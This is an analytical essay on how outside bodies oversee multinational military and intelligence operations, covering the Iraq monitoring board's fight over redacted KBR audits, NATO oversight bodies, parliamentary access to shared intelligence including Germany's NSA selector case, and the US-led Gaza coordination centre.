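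The United States first paid for the contract with its own money. From September 2003, the occupation authority's spending committee voted to put nearly $1.4 billion of Iraqi money into it, according to the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction's *Attestation Engagement Concerning the Award of Non-Competitive Contract DACA63-03-D-0005* (2005). The Open Society Institute suspected that the Pentagon switched to Iraqi funds because Congress would not let it spend a new reconstruction budget on large contracts awarded without competition. But Congress passed that restriction in November, so it does not fully explain votes that began in September.

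The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits contracts for the Pentagon, was already examining KBR's costs. On 5 April 2004 the board's chairman, Jean-Pierre Halbwachs, wrote to the head of the occupation authority, Paul Bremer, to ask for copies of its audits. Bremer answered on 22 April that his staff were trying to obtain them from other US agencies. The board repeated its request over the following months, and in September it publicly expressed "strong concern" about the delay. The copies arrived in October, more than three months after Bremer's authority had ceased to exist.

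Large parts of the board's copies of the audits were blacked out. Waxman's staff later compared these copies with the originals and counted at least 463 deleted references to questioned costs. Halbwachs said the deletions made it impossible to tell how large the alleged overcharges were. Waxman also found that the Pentagon had completed five updated audits in February 2005 but had not given the board any of them.

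In their original and updated audits, the Pentagon's auditors challenged $212.3 million of costs on work worth $1.69 billion, or about one dollar in eight. Salon's *Accounting for $108 million in overcharges* (2005) cites a $27.5 million charge, which the auditors called "illogical", for transporting cooking and heating fuel that had cost $82,100.

Waxman described the whole $212.3 million as overcharges and questioned costs. "Questioned costs" is the safer term, because the auditors were advising the Corps on which costs to reject and the Corps had not yet decided. The board still needed this kind of advice because it showed where to look.

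Pentagon officials defended the deletions at a congressional hearing on 21 June 2005. DVIDS's *Officials Work to Clear Up Misconceptions About Funding in Iraq* (2005), an article from the US military's news service, summarises the case made by David Norquist, the Pentagon's observer on the board. Lawyers had told his department that it could not give a company's confidential data to anyone outside the US government without the company's consent. KBR refused, citing the Trade Secrets Act, so the Pentagon asked the company to mark the passages it considered protected.

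Officials may really have feared breaking the law by releasing the full audits. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *U.S. war contractors redact hundreds of documents* (2005) reports that Waxman himself said Pentagon lawyers had threatened officials with criminal charges if they did so. But KBR told the Corps in writing that it had also removed passages it believed to be "factually incorrect or misleading". Protecting trade secrets does not justify deleting criticism that the company disputes. The Pentagon had also announced one of its findings against KBR, a suspected $61 million overcharge, at a press conference in December 2003.

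Christopher Shays, who chaired the hearing and was a Republican like the president, also criticized the deletions, calling them "a self-inflicted wound" (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Development Fund for Iraq*, 2005, hearing transcript). He objected to careless talk of fraud, but thought the Pentagon had deferred to an absurdly broad idea of what was confidential.

Shays suggested that the government should have made contractors accept disclosure to the board when it negotiated their contracts. Another member of the subcommittee asked whether the government could have arranged for openness from the start. An officer from the Corps answered that nobody there had known Iraqi money would be involved when KBR started work. The spending committee probably had a better opportunity in September 2003, when it could have made KBR's consent to disclosure a condition of using the Iraqi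 fund.

The board eventually received complete copies. UN News' *US should ‘seek resolution’ with Iraq over Kellogg, Brown and Root contract* reports that Waxman had already put them on the internet by then.

### What the later audits found

On 22 June 2004 the board ordered a special audit of contracts awarded without competition. The occupation authority was supposed to arrange the tender for the audit but dissolved six days later, and the process had to start again under the new Iraqi government. In October the United States offered to commission the audit itself, arguing that Iraqi officials would struggle to obtain documents that were confidential or held abroad.

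The board accepted in principle and agreed the terms in December. This arrangement had one advantage. A Pentagon official told Congress that the auditors knew from the start that their report would go to the board, so they could leave out material that the Pentagon would otherwise have had to remove.

The results reached the board in October 2005, more than fifteen months after it ordered the audit. The board's statement, reprinted in Global Trade Review's *Iraq Development Fund sets record straight*, lists 24 contracts worth $1.963 billion. KBR's contract accounted for $1.367 billion of that, about 70 per cent. KPMG had won the job of auditing all 24 but withdrew from auditing KBR's because of a conflict of interest. Bowen's office, part of the US government, took over that audit, and the board complained that it had learned of the change very late.

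In the other 23 contracts, KPMG found cases of missing justifications for avoiding competition, missing proof of delivery and discrepancies in the bills. Bowen's office, however, found that the Corps had properly justified giving KBR the work, because the company had written the secret plan for repairing Iraq's oil industry and already had staff with security clearance. The office also found that the goods on the invoices matched those in the delivery records.

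But Bowen's office did not decide whether the prices were fair. That decision had to wait for the Pentagon's final audit of KBR's costs. The Pentagon's auditors were still questioning $208.5 million, and $1.169 billion had already left the fund. The board recommended that the United States settle the matter with Iraq and quickly repay any amounts it could not show to be fair.

UN News' *Monitoring Board for Iraq finds transportation costs by contractor ‘very high’*, on the board's November 2006 statement, reports that a later audit by the accounting firm Crowe Chizek judged the Corps' settlements with KBR reasonable. The firm also found that transport had made up as much as 86 per cent of the cost of some contracts, and the board continued to question whether that was justified.

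The two views are compatible if a settlement can be reasonable after the money has been spent. *Report says Defense weighed audit findings on questioned payments* (Government Executive, 2007) describes the most recent of these reviews, in which Congress's audit office examined the Corps's decision to pay. Corps officials expected to lose in court if they refused to reimburse KBR for costs it had already incurred. The Pentagon also paid KBR $57 million in performance fees, just over half the maximum, without following key parts of its own guidelines.

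### Where the board gained and lost time

Publication seems to have been the board's most useful power. Its minutes and press statements recorded each request and each failure to answer, and Waxman cited them when he set out the delays. Congress could press the Pentagon in ways the board could not, although it too waited five months for the complete audits. The board's power to approve the auditor also helped, because it let the board reject an unsuitable firm.

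The arrangements for hiring auditors were much weaker. The board could choose the subject of an audit but needed the occupation authority, or later another government, to sign the contract. With its own budget, it could have hired accountants in December 2003, though they might still have met resistance when they asked for files. The board's right to see all relevant records also helped little against the Pentagon, which held the KBR audits and was bound by American law.

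The most damaging problem was the delay in auditing. By the time the occupation authority closed on 28 June 2004, it had committed about $19.7 billion of the fund's money. KPMG presented its first audit sixteen days later, on 14 July. The audit could still help the Iraqi ministries that went on spending, but it came too late to change the behaviour of the people it criticised. The board could have begun months earlier if the Security Council had attached finished terms of reference to resolution 1483 or limited spending until an auditor was in place.

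The war in Iraq explains some of the delay, since staff changed often, travel was dangerous and much of the country relied on cash. Fayezul Choudhury, the World Bank's member, said in late 2005 that nobody questioned either government's willingness to cooperate, even though the special audit had taken "an extraordinarily long time". But the violence does not explain the dispute over the terms of reference or the deletions from audits held in the United States.

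The board outlasted the operation it was created to monitor. The Council extended its term several times and closed it in 2011. Without the first extension, the board would have dissolved before reading any completed audits.

### The Nuclear Planning Group

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group shows what a committee can do when its members belong to the consortium. In the early 1960s several allies without nuclear weapons, West Germany above all, wanted more influence over American weapons that might be fired from their territory or land on it. The United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile-carrying ships that several allies would jointly own and crew. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles.

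The plan divided the allies. The Soviet Union also objected that it would bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons, which complicated talks on a treaty to stop their spread. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, offered consultation instead. A temporary committee of defence ministers began work in 1965, and NATO agreed in December 1966 to make the arrangement permanent. The Nuclear Planning Group held its first meeting in Washington in April 1967.

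Under this bargain, the allies gave up the idea of a jointly owned force and received regular information about American weapons and plans. They also helped write policy, including the 1969 guidelines on how NATO might first use short-range nuclear weapons in a war. The American president kept the final decision on using American weapons. The United States had promised in 1962 to consult its allies before using them, but only if time and circumstances allowed.

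This was a real improvement for a West German defence minister, who could question his American counterpart in private and argue over a policy before NATO adopted it. The Iraq board, by contrast, usually learned of spending after it had happened. The United States could also share more with a small group of ministers bound by secrecy than with a body that published its minutes.

That secrecy also prevents the group from serving as outside oversight. Its members help make the policy they discuss, and a minister who disagrees with it has to defend it at home as NATO's common position. A parliament learns only what its own minister is allowed and willing to tell it. The group made the smaller allies better informed, and perhaps more influential, without giving anyone outside NATO a way to check what they had been told.

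### NATO's auditors

The International Board of Auditors for NATO is closer to an outside check, although it is part of the organisation it audits. Governments nominate candidates, and the North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a seat, appoints the auditors for fixed terms. The auditors report to the Council and may not take instructions from the governments that nominated them or from the managers whose accounts they examine.

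NATO's auditors check the accounts of its headquarters, agencies and jointly funded projects, and assess whether these bodies spend money effectively. Joint funding makes up well under 1 per cent of the allies' defence spending. When a member pays to send its own aircraft on a NATO operation, that country's national auditors are responsible for examining the cost. The accounts that NATO's auditors approve therefore contain little information about how the alliance fought a war.

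The auditors need the Council's agreement to release a report, and because the Council works by consensus, one government can block publication. The Iraq board, by contrast, had to publish every audit, with exceptions only for sensitive material.

National audit offices, notably the Netherlands Court of Audit, have pressed NATO for years to publish more. Their parliaments help fund the alliance, and audits kept inside NATO do not help legislators decide whether to continue that funding. At the 2014 Wales summit, NATO's leaders called for more work on financial transparency and accountability. NATO now publishes its auditors' annual reports and many financial audits on its website. Classified reports remain closed, and the release of the others still depends on the governments whose joint spending the auditors examined.

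## Parliaments and the partner's veto over shared information

A parliament that pays for part of a multinational operation usually has to ask its own government about the rest of it. The government can report on the troops it sent, but it may know much less about the other contingents and may have promised its allies not to disclose what it does know.

### The double democratic deficit

Born and Hänggi (2005), in *The Use of Force under International Auspices*, describe a "double democratic deficit" in multinational military operations. At home, many parliaments have little power over their government's decisions to send troops abroad. Internationally, no parliament has authority over the organisation or coalition that runs the operation.

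Stronger national parliaments would not make up for the lack of an international one. If ten states contributed to an air campaign and each parliament examined its own squadron thoroughly, all ten could still miss the work of the joint headquarters, which combines intelligence from several states and assigns each squadron its targets.

A Belgian briefing shows the kind of information a parliament receives. On 12 December 2025, the defence minister and a senior officer briefed the defence committee on the next year's deployments. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Plan d'opérations 2026* (2025) reproduces their slides, which explain most operations under the headings what, why, how, who and where. For Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against Islamic State, the slides list Belgian radar operators in the United States, an analyst in Jordan, intelligence support in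 Iraq, staff at the coalition's headquarters and an officer at US Central Command. Some of these people probably see much of what the coalition does, but the slides give only their posts. For a possible coalition force in Ukraine, the committee received a reference to a separate file.

Born and Hänggi judge parliaments by their authority, ability and attitude, a scheme they take from the British legislator Bruce George. Of the sixteen NATO or EU countries they studied, eight had parliaments with no right to approve a deployment beforehand, including Belgium, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Prior approval matters because once troops have left, a parliament can seldom bring them home without endangering the mission or the country's reputation. Resources varied even more. The Norwegian defence committee had one staff member and the US Senate's had fifty. Hungary's committee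 had €4,000 a year to spend, against €5.8 million for the Senate's.

These figures are two decades old, and some of the rules have changed. Since 2008, for example, the French government has needed parliament's approval to continue an operation beyond four months. But legal powers do not help much if the parliamentary majority wants to protect its ministers, or if ministers give parliament false information, as happened in the Netherlands after the Hawija bombing.

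Timing is another difficulty. Born (2004), in *Parliaments and the deployment of troops abroad under UN, NATO and EU auspices*, complains that governments reach decisions in secret abroad and then bring parliaments "take it or leave it" proposals. In NATO, there may be several decisions to vote on rather than one. Between the autumn of 1998 and 1999, the allies had to settle whether to act in Kosovo, who would take part, what would trigger an attack, who would command it and how to choose targets. A legislator who approved of intervening had not necessarily approved of the targets.

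Ad hoc coalitions are even harder to oversee because they have no permanent institution to which an assembly of legislators could be attached. Born and Hänggi expect the leading contributor to define the mandate and command structure, leaving smaller contributors little room to negotiate. In that case, the smaller contributors' parliaments will have even less influence than their governments, and oversight of the whole operation will rest mainly on the leading contributor's legislature.

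### Assemblies of national legislators

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, founded in 1955, is a debating body with no powers over NATO missions. National parliaments choose its delegates from their own members, so opposition parties are represented and the membership changes after elections. *Parliamentary Oversight of International Operations* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), a study by the Assembly and DCAF, a Geneva centre on the governance of armed forces, notes that the Assembly is institutionally separate from NATO. This separation protects its independence but also excludes it from the confidential talks in which governments agree on operations.

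The Assembly is more useful as a place where legislators can compare what their governments have told them. If a Canadian delegate mentions that Ottawa has disclosed its rules for handling detainees, a Danish colleague can ask Copenhagen to do the same. The 2023 study does something similar on a larger scale, using a survey of the national delegations to compare their parliaments' powers. Born and Hänggi wanted parliaments to go further and produce joint annual reports, so that all of them would have the same information.

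Governments had more obligations to the Assembly of the Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation founded on a treaty of 1948 and its revision in 1954. Article IX of the revised treaty required the WEU's governing Council to send an annual report to the Assembly, which was made up of national legislators. *The Assembly of WEU*, an early account by the WEU Assembly, describes how the 108 members used the report. Their committees studied it and wrote replies. A minister presented it in person and took questions, and an absolute majority of the members could pass a motion disagreeing with it. The Council also had to reply in writing to recommendations and written questions, and it agreed to report every six months from 1986.

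These terms were better than those the Security Council has obtained from most coalitions, because readers of a report had a right to reply and to receive an answer. However, the Assembly admitted that it had "mainly moral authority", and it could only give an opinion on the budget of the WEU's ministerial bodies. CVCE's *The statutory bodies of WEU* adds that the governments' own representatives adopted both the annual report and the replies, so legislators who doubted an answer had to go back to the people who had approved it.

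The Assembly kept its rights long after they stopped being useful. In 2000 the WEU's operational work moved to the EU, where governments had no equivalent duty to report to national legislators. The WEU Assembly's *About the Assembly* (2005) complains that neither the Assembly nor the European Parliament had the powers over EU operations that the old treaty provided for WEU operations. Some informal contact survived, since the same ambassadors sat on the corresponding WEU and EU committees.

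The European Parliament considered itself the only supranational body that could legitimately monitor EU defence policy. In March 2010 it called on governments to end the treaty on which the rival assembly depended (B2, *The European Parliament wants the end of WEU*, 2010). The WEU's ten member states announced on 31 March that they would close the whole organisation by the end of June 2011 (Egmont Institute, 2013). A conference of national and European legislators has met twice a year since 2012 to discuss EU foreign and defence policy, but its conclusions are not binding. A duty to report is therefore safer if it applies to the operation, whichever organisation runs it.

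### Closed committees and open questions

National parliaments can try to get more information from their own governments. Some let a few members read secret material in closed sessions, while others rely on public questions and unclassified documents.

Belgium has a closed committee on military missions abroad. In October 2016, Russia accused the Belgian air force of killing civilians in Syria. *Civil Oversight?* (Saideman 2019) reports that the committee met, the government showed it enough to prove the accusation baseless, and the opposition was satisfied. Saideman and Philippe Lagassé call this approach "community policing", an alternative to McCubbins and Schwartz's "police patrols" and "fire alarms". Legislators leave decisions to the government, which keeps them well informed in return. This lets legislators learn a lot with little effort, but it depends on continued trust.

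The Syrian accusation was a relatively easy test for such a committee, because Belgium's own records could show where Belgian aircraft had been. A question about another coalition member's intelligence would have been harder to answer. The public could not see the evidence and had to trust the legislators' account.

Members of a closed committee are also restricted in what they can say publicly about what they learn. The Brussels Times' *Theo Francken risks expulsion from parliamentary committee over Twitter leak* reports that the Belgian defence minister demanded the removal of Francken, an opposition member, after he posted on Twitter that Belgium would not continue in a French-led mission in Mali. Some Canadian legislators would rather not have access on these terms. iNFOnews' *Study says Canada is too lax on civilian oversight of the military* reports that Randall Garrison, a former opposition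 MP, opposed security clearances because he would then be unable to say anything publicly about what he learned.

New Zealand's committee examines budgets and purchases in public, using unclassified information from the ministry and the armed forces. Anyone can check its work, but it is poorly placed to examine a secret operation. Saideman and Lagassé's 2019 research presented the committee as a success for trust and transparency, but Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald wrote in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) that party discipline in New Zealand usually stifles oversight. Both may be true if officials there are more willing to explain themselves than governing-party legislators are to challenge them.

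A study by three scholars compared fifteen democracies on whether legislators could get information, whether they wanted to use it, and whether the armed forces would care if they did. Only the German Bundestag matched the US Congress. Elsewhere, many members of defence committees could not see classified information, and most of the officers interviewed said they thought little or not at all about the legislature when making decisions.

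In their book *Overseen or Overlooked?*, Auerswald, Lagassé and Saideman (2025) expected British-style parliaments, continental parliaments and presidential congresses to oversee the military differently, but they found good and bad overseers in all three groups. Which committees had the job and how tightly the executive controlled them mattered more. British MPs, for instance, rebel more readily than Canadian ones and oversee the military more vigorously, although the two parliaments have much the same form.

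The scholars recommend modest reforms, such as a dedicated defence committee whose members can read classified material. Moore (2026), in *Book Notes*, thinks they give too little attention to the real problem, and asks how the way parties choose their leaders affects legislators' independence. His objection has some force, since a clearance lets members read a damaging document but gives them no reason to embarrass a party leader with it.

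Even an independent legislator with a clearance faces a further obstacle in a consortium, where the most important secrets may belong to another state.

### Originator control

Originator control, also called the third-party rule, bars a state from passing on shared intelligence without the consent of the state that supplied it. A German minister may therefore hold an American document but not be allowed to show it to the Bundestag without American consent. Because the dominant member supplies most of a consortium's intelligence, the rule gives it something close to a veto over what its partners' overseers may read.

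The argument for applying the rule to overseers goes like this:

1. States share secret intelligence only if they trust the recipient to keep it secret.
2. A recipient breaks that trust if it shows the material to a third party without the supplier's consent.
3. An overseer is a third party.
4. A recipient that wants to go on receiving intelligence must therefore keep it from its overseers, unless the supplier agrees.

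The claim about trust is largely right. A leak can expose an informant or warn a target to change phones, and the supplier cannot punish a leaker in another country. But states also share intelligence to get something in return, such as access to a partner's cables or bases, so an offended supplier might send less for a while rather than stop altogether.

Unauthorised disclosures may not all do the same damage. Letting one inspector read a file in a guarded room carries much less risk than sending copies to a committee.

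The argument depends most heavily on treating an overseer as a third party. Analysts, technicians, government lawyers and ministers in the receiving state already see shared intelligence, and nobody asks the supplier about each of them. They count as insiders because they need the material for their work and can go to prison for leaking it, and the same can be true of an inspector.

Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden accept this reasoning and do not treat their specialist oversight bodies as third parties. For example, the Dutch committee that reviews the intelligence services can examine their files directly, including material from abroad. All three countries still exchange intelligence with foreign partners, which is evidence against the prediction that partners will stop sharing if an overseer can see the material.

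The Belgian case is weaker evidence about parliaments than about specialist bodies. A specialist body can do its job without publishing secrets, whereas an opposition politician on a committee of inquiry is there partly to expose the government. A definition in Belgian law also does not bind the United States, which may withhold material if it regards an overseer as an outsider. The recipient could reduce this risk by writing its overseers' access into the sharing agreement. The supplier might then share less, but it could not claim that giving overseers access broke the agreement.

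### The German search terms

Germany's dispute over American search terms tested the argument in court. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had been searching data diverted from an internet hub on behalf of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The NSA supplied the search terms, or "selectors", such as phone numbers and email addresses. The BND was responsible for filtering out those that violated German interests.

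In the summer of 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the press reported that this joint surveillance had affected EU offices and people protected by German basic rights. In March 2014, the Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry to establish how much the BND had known about American spying on German targets. The best evidence was the list of selectors that the NSA had requested and the BND had rejected.

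The government consulted Washington and then refused to hand over the lists. As a compromise, the governing parties chose Kurt Graulich, a former judge of the Federal Administrative Court, to read them and report to the committee without naming individual targets. After about four months of work, he delivered his report in October 2015, in versions with different levels of secrecy. It covered roughly 40,000 rejected selectors. Graulich concluded that the NSA had broken its agreement with Germany, notably by searching for European government targets.

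The committee now knew what kinds of targets the NSA had sought, but it could not check how Graulich had sorted them. The two opposition groups, the Greens and the Left, and two members of the inquiry took the government to the Federal Constitutional Court. The commission that supervises telephone and internet surveillance brought its own case to obtain the lists. That case failed on technical grounds, according to Associated Press' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016).

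The court decided the inquiry's case on 13 October 2016 and, according to DW's *Court rules out access to NSA's 'selectors' list* (2016), published the order on 15 November. The opposition won several of the arguments. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *In the particular case of NSA selector lists* (2016) explains that the inquiry's right to evidence covered the lists, and that neither Graulich's appointment nor his report had satisfied that right. The government could not rely solely on its promise to the Americans, because international commitments do not rank as constitutional law in Germany.

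But the constitution also obliges the state to protect people's lives and freedom, and the Federal Constitutional Court regarded cooperation with foreign services as one way of doing so. The United States had told the German government that it considered the inquiry an "external observer", so giving the inquiry the lists would go beyond the purpose for which the NSA had supplied them. In its full order, the court referred to steps Washington had already taken in response to the affair and to further consequences it had announced if Germany handed over the lists. The judges thought even a temporary loss of intelligence could leave an intolerable gap in security. They gave the government wide latitude in predicting how the Americans would react.

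The judges then weighed this danger against what the inquiry stood to gain. The government had already told the inquiry about the focus of the cooperation, how the selectors were compiled and filtered, and how many the BND had rejected. The judges considered the targets' names mainly of general political interest and not crucial to overseeing the German government. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore saw no risk of an oversight "vacuum".

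This last point is the strongest part of the decision. The inquiry was examining the BND's conduct, and numbers and categories can show much about that, but not everything. For example, if the BND had spent years searching for addresses at an allied ministry, the names might have shown that its staff should have noticed sooner.

The judges' reasoning about the American threat is more troubling, because it gives a dominant partner an incentive to make threats. The more serious the consequences a partner announces, the stronger the government's case for secrecy becomes, and a court that reviews the government's forecast only lightly will struggle to spot a bluff. However, the judges could not test Washington's intentions without risking the cooperation itself.

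Saideman and colleagues rank the Bundestag with the US Congress as the best-informed of the legislatures they studied, but its inquiry finished in June 2017 without being able to read the lists that Germany's own intelligence service had in its files.

### What German law requires now

A second case changed the position of specialist overseers. Foreign journalists and the campaign group Reporters Without Borders challenged a 2016 law on the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. On 19 May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that German authorities must respect the privacy of communications and press freedom even when they spy on foreigners outside Germany. It declared the law unconstitutional and gave the Bundestag until the end of 2021 to replace it.

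The judges held that people under secret surveillance can rarely challenge it in court, because they do not know about it, so someone else must check its legality for them. They called for a court-like body with independent members and an administrative body that could examine the whole surveillance process on its own initiative. Both needed enough staff, money and access to files. The judges also required that the third-party rule not obstruct this supervision. The government would have to design the new bodies, and its future arrangements with foreign services, so that partners no longer had reason to treat the overseers as third parties.

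The BND also had to check a partner's search terms before using them. Such a check would have mattered in the NSA affair, where many unsuitable search terms went unnoticed for years.

The Bundestag passed a law in 2021 creating the Independent Control Council, which started work in January 2022. Six former federal judges make up its court-like part and review the legality of important surveillance measures, often before they begin. A separate administrative part checks the BND's other technical surveillance. Parliament's intelligence panel elects the judges, and the Council reports to the panel at least every six months.

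The legislators gained much less. The 2016 order still stands, so a new committee of inquiry that demanded a partner's lists would probably be refused too. By law, the government must inform the intelligence panel only about material that the German services have the right to control, so a partner could still veto disclosure. The two court decisions are consistent if they depended on how likely the information was to become public. Germany now has overseers who can examine shared surveillance in secret, but its elected representatives learn of the results mostly at second hand.

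In October 2024 the Constitutional Court found fault with a separate law that lets the BND intercept communications between Germany and other countries to detect cyberattacks. One reason was that independent supervision was too weak. The court gave the Bundestag until 31 December 2026 to correct the law.

### Cooperation among overseers

A specialist body with full access at home can check what its country's service sent abroad, but not what the partner did with it. Overseers in several countries have therefore begun to work together.

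The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have shared signals intelligence since the 1940s. Their non-parliamentary oversight bodies set up the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council in 2016. Its members include the inspectors general of Australia, New Zealand and the American intelligence community, two Canadian review bodies and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, but no parliamentary committees.

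The Council's charter allows members to exchange views on matters of common concern and compare their methods. They may explore where they can cooperate on reviews and share the results, if their laws permit. The charter also encourages openness with the public and contact with overseers in other countries. The members meet in person every year.

None of this gives a Council member the right to enter another country's agency or read its files. If a Canadian reviewer suspects that a partner service's tip came from a prisoner under torture, the reviewer can examine how the Canadian agency handled it. The reviewer can also discuss with a foreign colleague how to investigate such cases, but Canadian secrecy law determines whether the reviewer can name this one. The Council may well help each member do its own job better, but it does not yet oversee the Five Eyes as a whole.

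In 2015 the intelligence oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland agreed that each would investigate how its own country's services exchanged data on people who had gone to fight for jihadist groups abroad. They asked similar questions and compared methods and general findings, but could not show one another the secret files.

The Counter Terrorism Group, through which European security services cooperate, showed the limits of this approach. Since 2016 its members have used a shared database in the Netherlands. The Dutch review committee could examine the Dutch service's part in it, but other countries' services also supplied and used the data. In a 2018 report the committee drew attention to the lack of common oversight of this jointly run system.

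The five bodies made a related proposal in a joint statement later that year: when two services have exchanged information, their overseers should be allowed to discuss it with each other. The usual argument for originator control is much weaker here, because both services already hold the material and each overseer may already examine its own service's copy. The discussion would not have to involve politicians, journalists or additional governments. The overseers have since formed a permanent working group, which the British commissioner's office joined, but they still need their national legislatures to relax the secrecy laws that prevent them from discussing individual cases.

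## Liaison officers, observers and resident overseers

Parliaments and review bodies mostly work in their own country, using information their own government holds. An outside body can learn more by placing a person inside the operation, but how much more depends on the person's role. A liaison officer works in the host's building and passes on what the host offers. An invited observer watches a single event, such as a military exercise. A resident overseer stays for months or years and may examine the host's records.

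| | Liaison officer | Invited observer | Resident overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The officer's own government or organisation | The government that accepts the invitation | The outside body, usually with the host's agreement |
| Who clears | The host, and the country where the post is | The host, usually without giving access to secrets | The host, often after a full security check |
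| Where the person may go | Rooms and meetings that the host opens | Places on the host's programme | Places and files that the founding agreement covers |
| Reports to | Home government or organisation | Home government | The outside body, and sometimes the public |
| Who can expel | The host or the country where the post is | The host, though the visit soon ends anyway | The host, by withdrawing clearance, at the risk of breaking the agreement |

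One person can combine roles, like the Dutch officer in the air headquarters of the coalition against Islamic State who could refuse missions on behalf of the Netherlands. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to a person's role, and it is safer to check whether they may open files that the host has not offered.

### The coordination centre in Kiryat Gat

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, opened the Civil-Military Coordination Center in southern Israel on 17 October 2025, a week after the Gaza ceasefire began. According to CENTCOM (2025), the staff would help move aid into Gaza and monitor the ceasefire, but no American troops would enter the territory. About 200 American soldiers set up the centre, and CENTCOM invited governments, aid organisations, international institutions and companies to join them.

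L'Orient Today's *What is the US Civil-Military Coordination Center initiative?* reports that about 600 people worked at the centre each day by December. Some 60 countries and organisations had representatives there, including British, French and Emirati officers and diplomats, UN agency staff and Israeli soldiers. infoLibre's *En el sur de Israel se está creando el futuro distópico*, a Spanish version of a Mediapart article, adds that no Palestinian official or civic group was invited. Governments wanted a place because no other forum on Gaza was open to them and because it might give them some influence over reconstruction.

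Long War Journal's *An inside look at the US-backed Civil-Military Coordination Center for Gaza stabilization* (2025) describes a visit on 20 November to the center's open floor, which was about half the size of a football field. A large screen showed the day's schedule and a map of the line between the Israeli-held part of Gaza and the rest. Another listed incidents from the previous 48 hours, including sniper fire at an Israeli patrol, and showed ceasefire violations falling from about 18 a week in October to fewer than 10. Working groups dealt with engineering, aid, security and civil government. One monitor displayed a draft plan for recruiting and screening Gazans and giving them basic police training.

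This is much more than a government would learn from a six-monthly report. But the centre had no American staff in Gaza and relied on others for its facts. L'Orient Today's diplomatic and humanitarian sources said that Hamas's complaints about Israel reached the Americans through Egypt and other partners, and that the Americans checked them against Israeli reports. Israeli officers in the building reported Palestinian violations directly. A liaison officer looking at the screen was therefore often reading a claim by one of the warring parties, after an American had decided how to treat it.

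Parts of the building were also closed to the visitors. The Israelis had one floor and the Americans another, with the international staff in between. By May 2026 the planned Gaza force had its own walled-off annex. Three sources told Reuters that American soldiers regularly refused to let allied representatives in, according to Ynetnews' *US to close flagship Gaza mission as Hamas tightens grip*.

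Visitors to the US-led Gaza coordination base may have revealed more than they intended. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel was recording meetings there, some covertly, and that the American commander, Lieutenant General Patrick Frank, had told an Israeli counterpart that "recording has to stop here" (Ynetnews' *Israel monitors US-led Gaza coordination base, sparking tensions*). The Jerusalem Post relayed a further allegation that staff had been told not to share sensitive information at the base. The Israeli military replied that it openly kept minutes of meetings it attended, as any professional organisation would.

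### Expulsion by the country next door to the war

The United States ran the centre, but it was in Israel, and foreign staff needed Israeli residency permits. This gave Israel influence over who could work there, which it used early. Several diplomats told L'Orient Today that in late 2025 the Americans stopped admitting European officials who were in contact with the Palestinian Authority, at Israel's request.

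In April 2026 Israel removed the Spanish representatives from the US-led Gaza coordination centre after Madrid criticised its policies in the occupied territories (Arnaout and Sio, 2026, *Israel expels European critics from US-led Gaza coordination center*). On 25 August it expelled the Dutch, citing a law against trade with Israeli settlements. They had to leave the centre at once and the country within a week (JNS, *UK, Israel trade barbs over London's possible Judea and Samaria sanctions*). Britain had the second-largest delegation after the United States and supplied the deputy commander. In September, after Britain imposed its own measures against settlements, Israel gave the British staff seven days to leave (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *Israel tells British consulate in East Jerusalem to close within 30 days*).

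None of Israel's stated reasons concerned what these officers had done at the centre. A government that values its place there now has a motive to soften its criticism of Israel on other subjects. Britain and the Netherlands still went ahead with their trade measures, but if other governments kept quiet to protect their places, news reports would not show it.

The centre has survived in a changed form. In May, diplomats told Reuters that Washington would close it, hand its work to the Gaza force and cut the American troops from around 190 to 40. The Board of Peace called any claim of closure "wrong" (Israel National News, *Trump administration to close Gaza monitoring center in Israel*). By August the centre had a new name, the International Gaza Support Center. At a press conference there on 3 December, the force's commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, said that up to 50 American staff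 officers and more than 15 from Kosovo, Morocco, Albania, Egypt and Jordan had prepared the force's deployment (JNS, *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*).

Khaleej Times' *Multinational peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days* (2026) reports that Jeffers expects to send up to 500 troops into Rafah, in the Israeli-held south of Gaza, within 60 days. Once they arrive, the annex will probably matter more than the open floor, because the force's orders and its first accounts of any shooting, which a liaison officer has no right to read, are likely to pass through it.

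### Observers under the Vienna Document

An invited observer sees less than a liaison officer but can rely on published rules. The best-developed rules are in the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The states adopted it in 1990 and last updated it in 2011. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, its main tools are yearly exchanges of military information, advance notice of exercises, inspections and the observation of exercises.

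According to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012), a government must notify other OSCE states of a military activity with at least 9,000 troops and let them observe one with at least 13,000. Notice is due 42 days ahead. Each invited state may send two observers, who get a briefing, maps and a guided view of the exercise and then report to their own governments. They can judge whether the forces they are shown are doing what the host described, but they cannot count soldiers at sites left off the programme.

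The rules have a gap for exercises that a government orders without warning its own troops. The government does not have to give notice of these 42 days ahead, only when they start. In February 2014 Russia held a surprise exercise with about 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea.

The longest dispute about numbers concerns Zapad ("West"), an exercise that Russia and Belarus hold every four years. In 2017 they declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the level at which they would have had to admit observers. Some Western estimates ran from 60,000 to 100,000. In 2021 Belarus reported 12,800 participants on its own territory, while Russia's defence ministry reported 200,000 overall.

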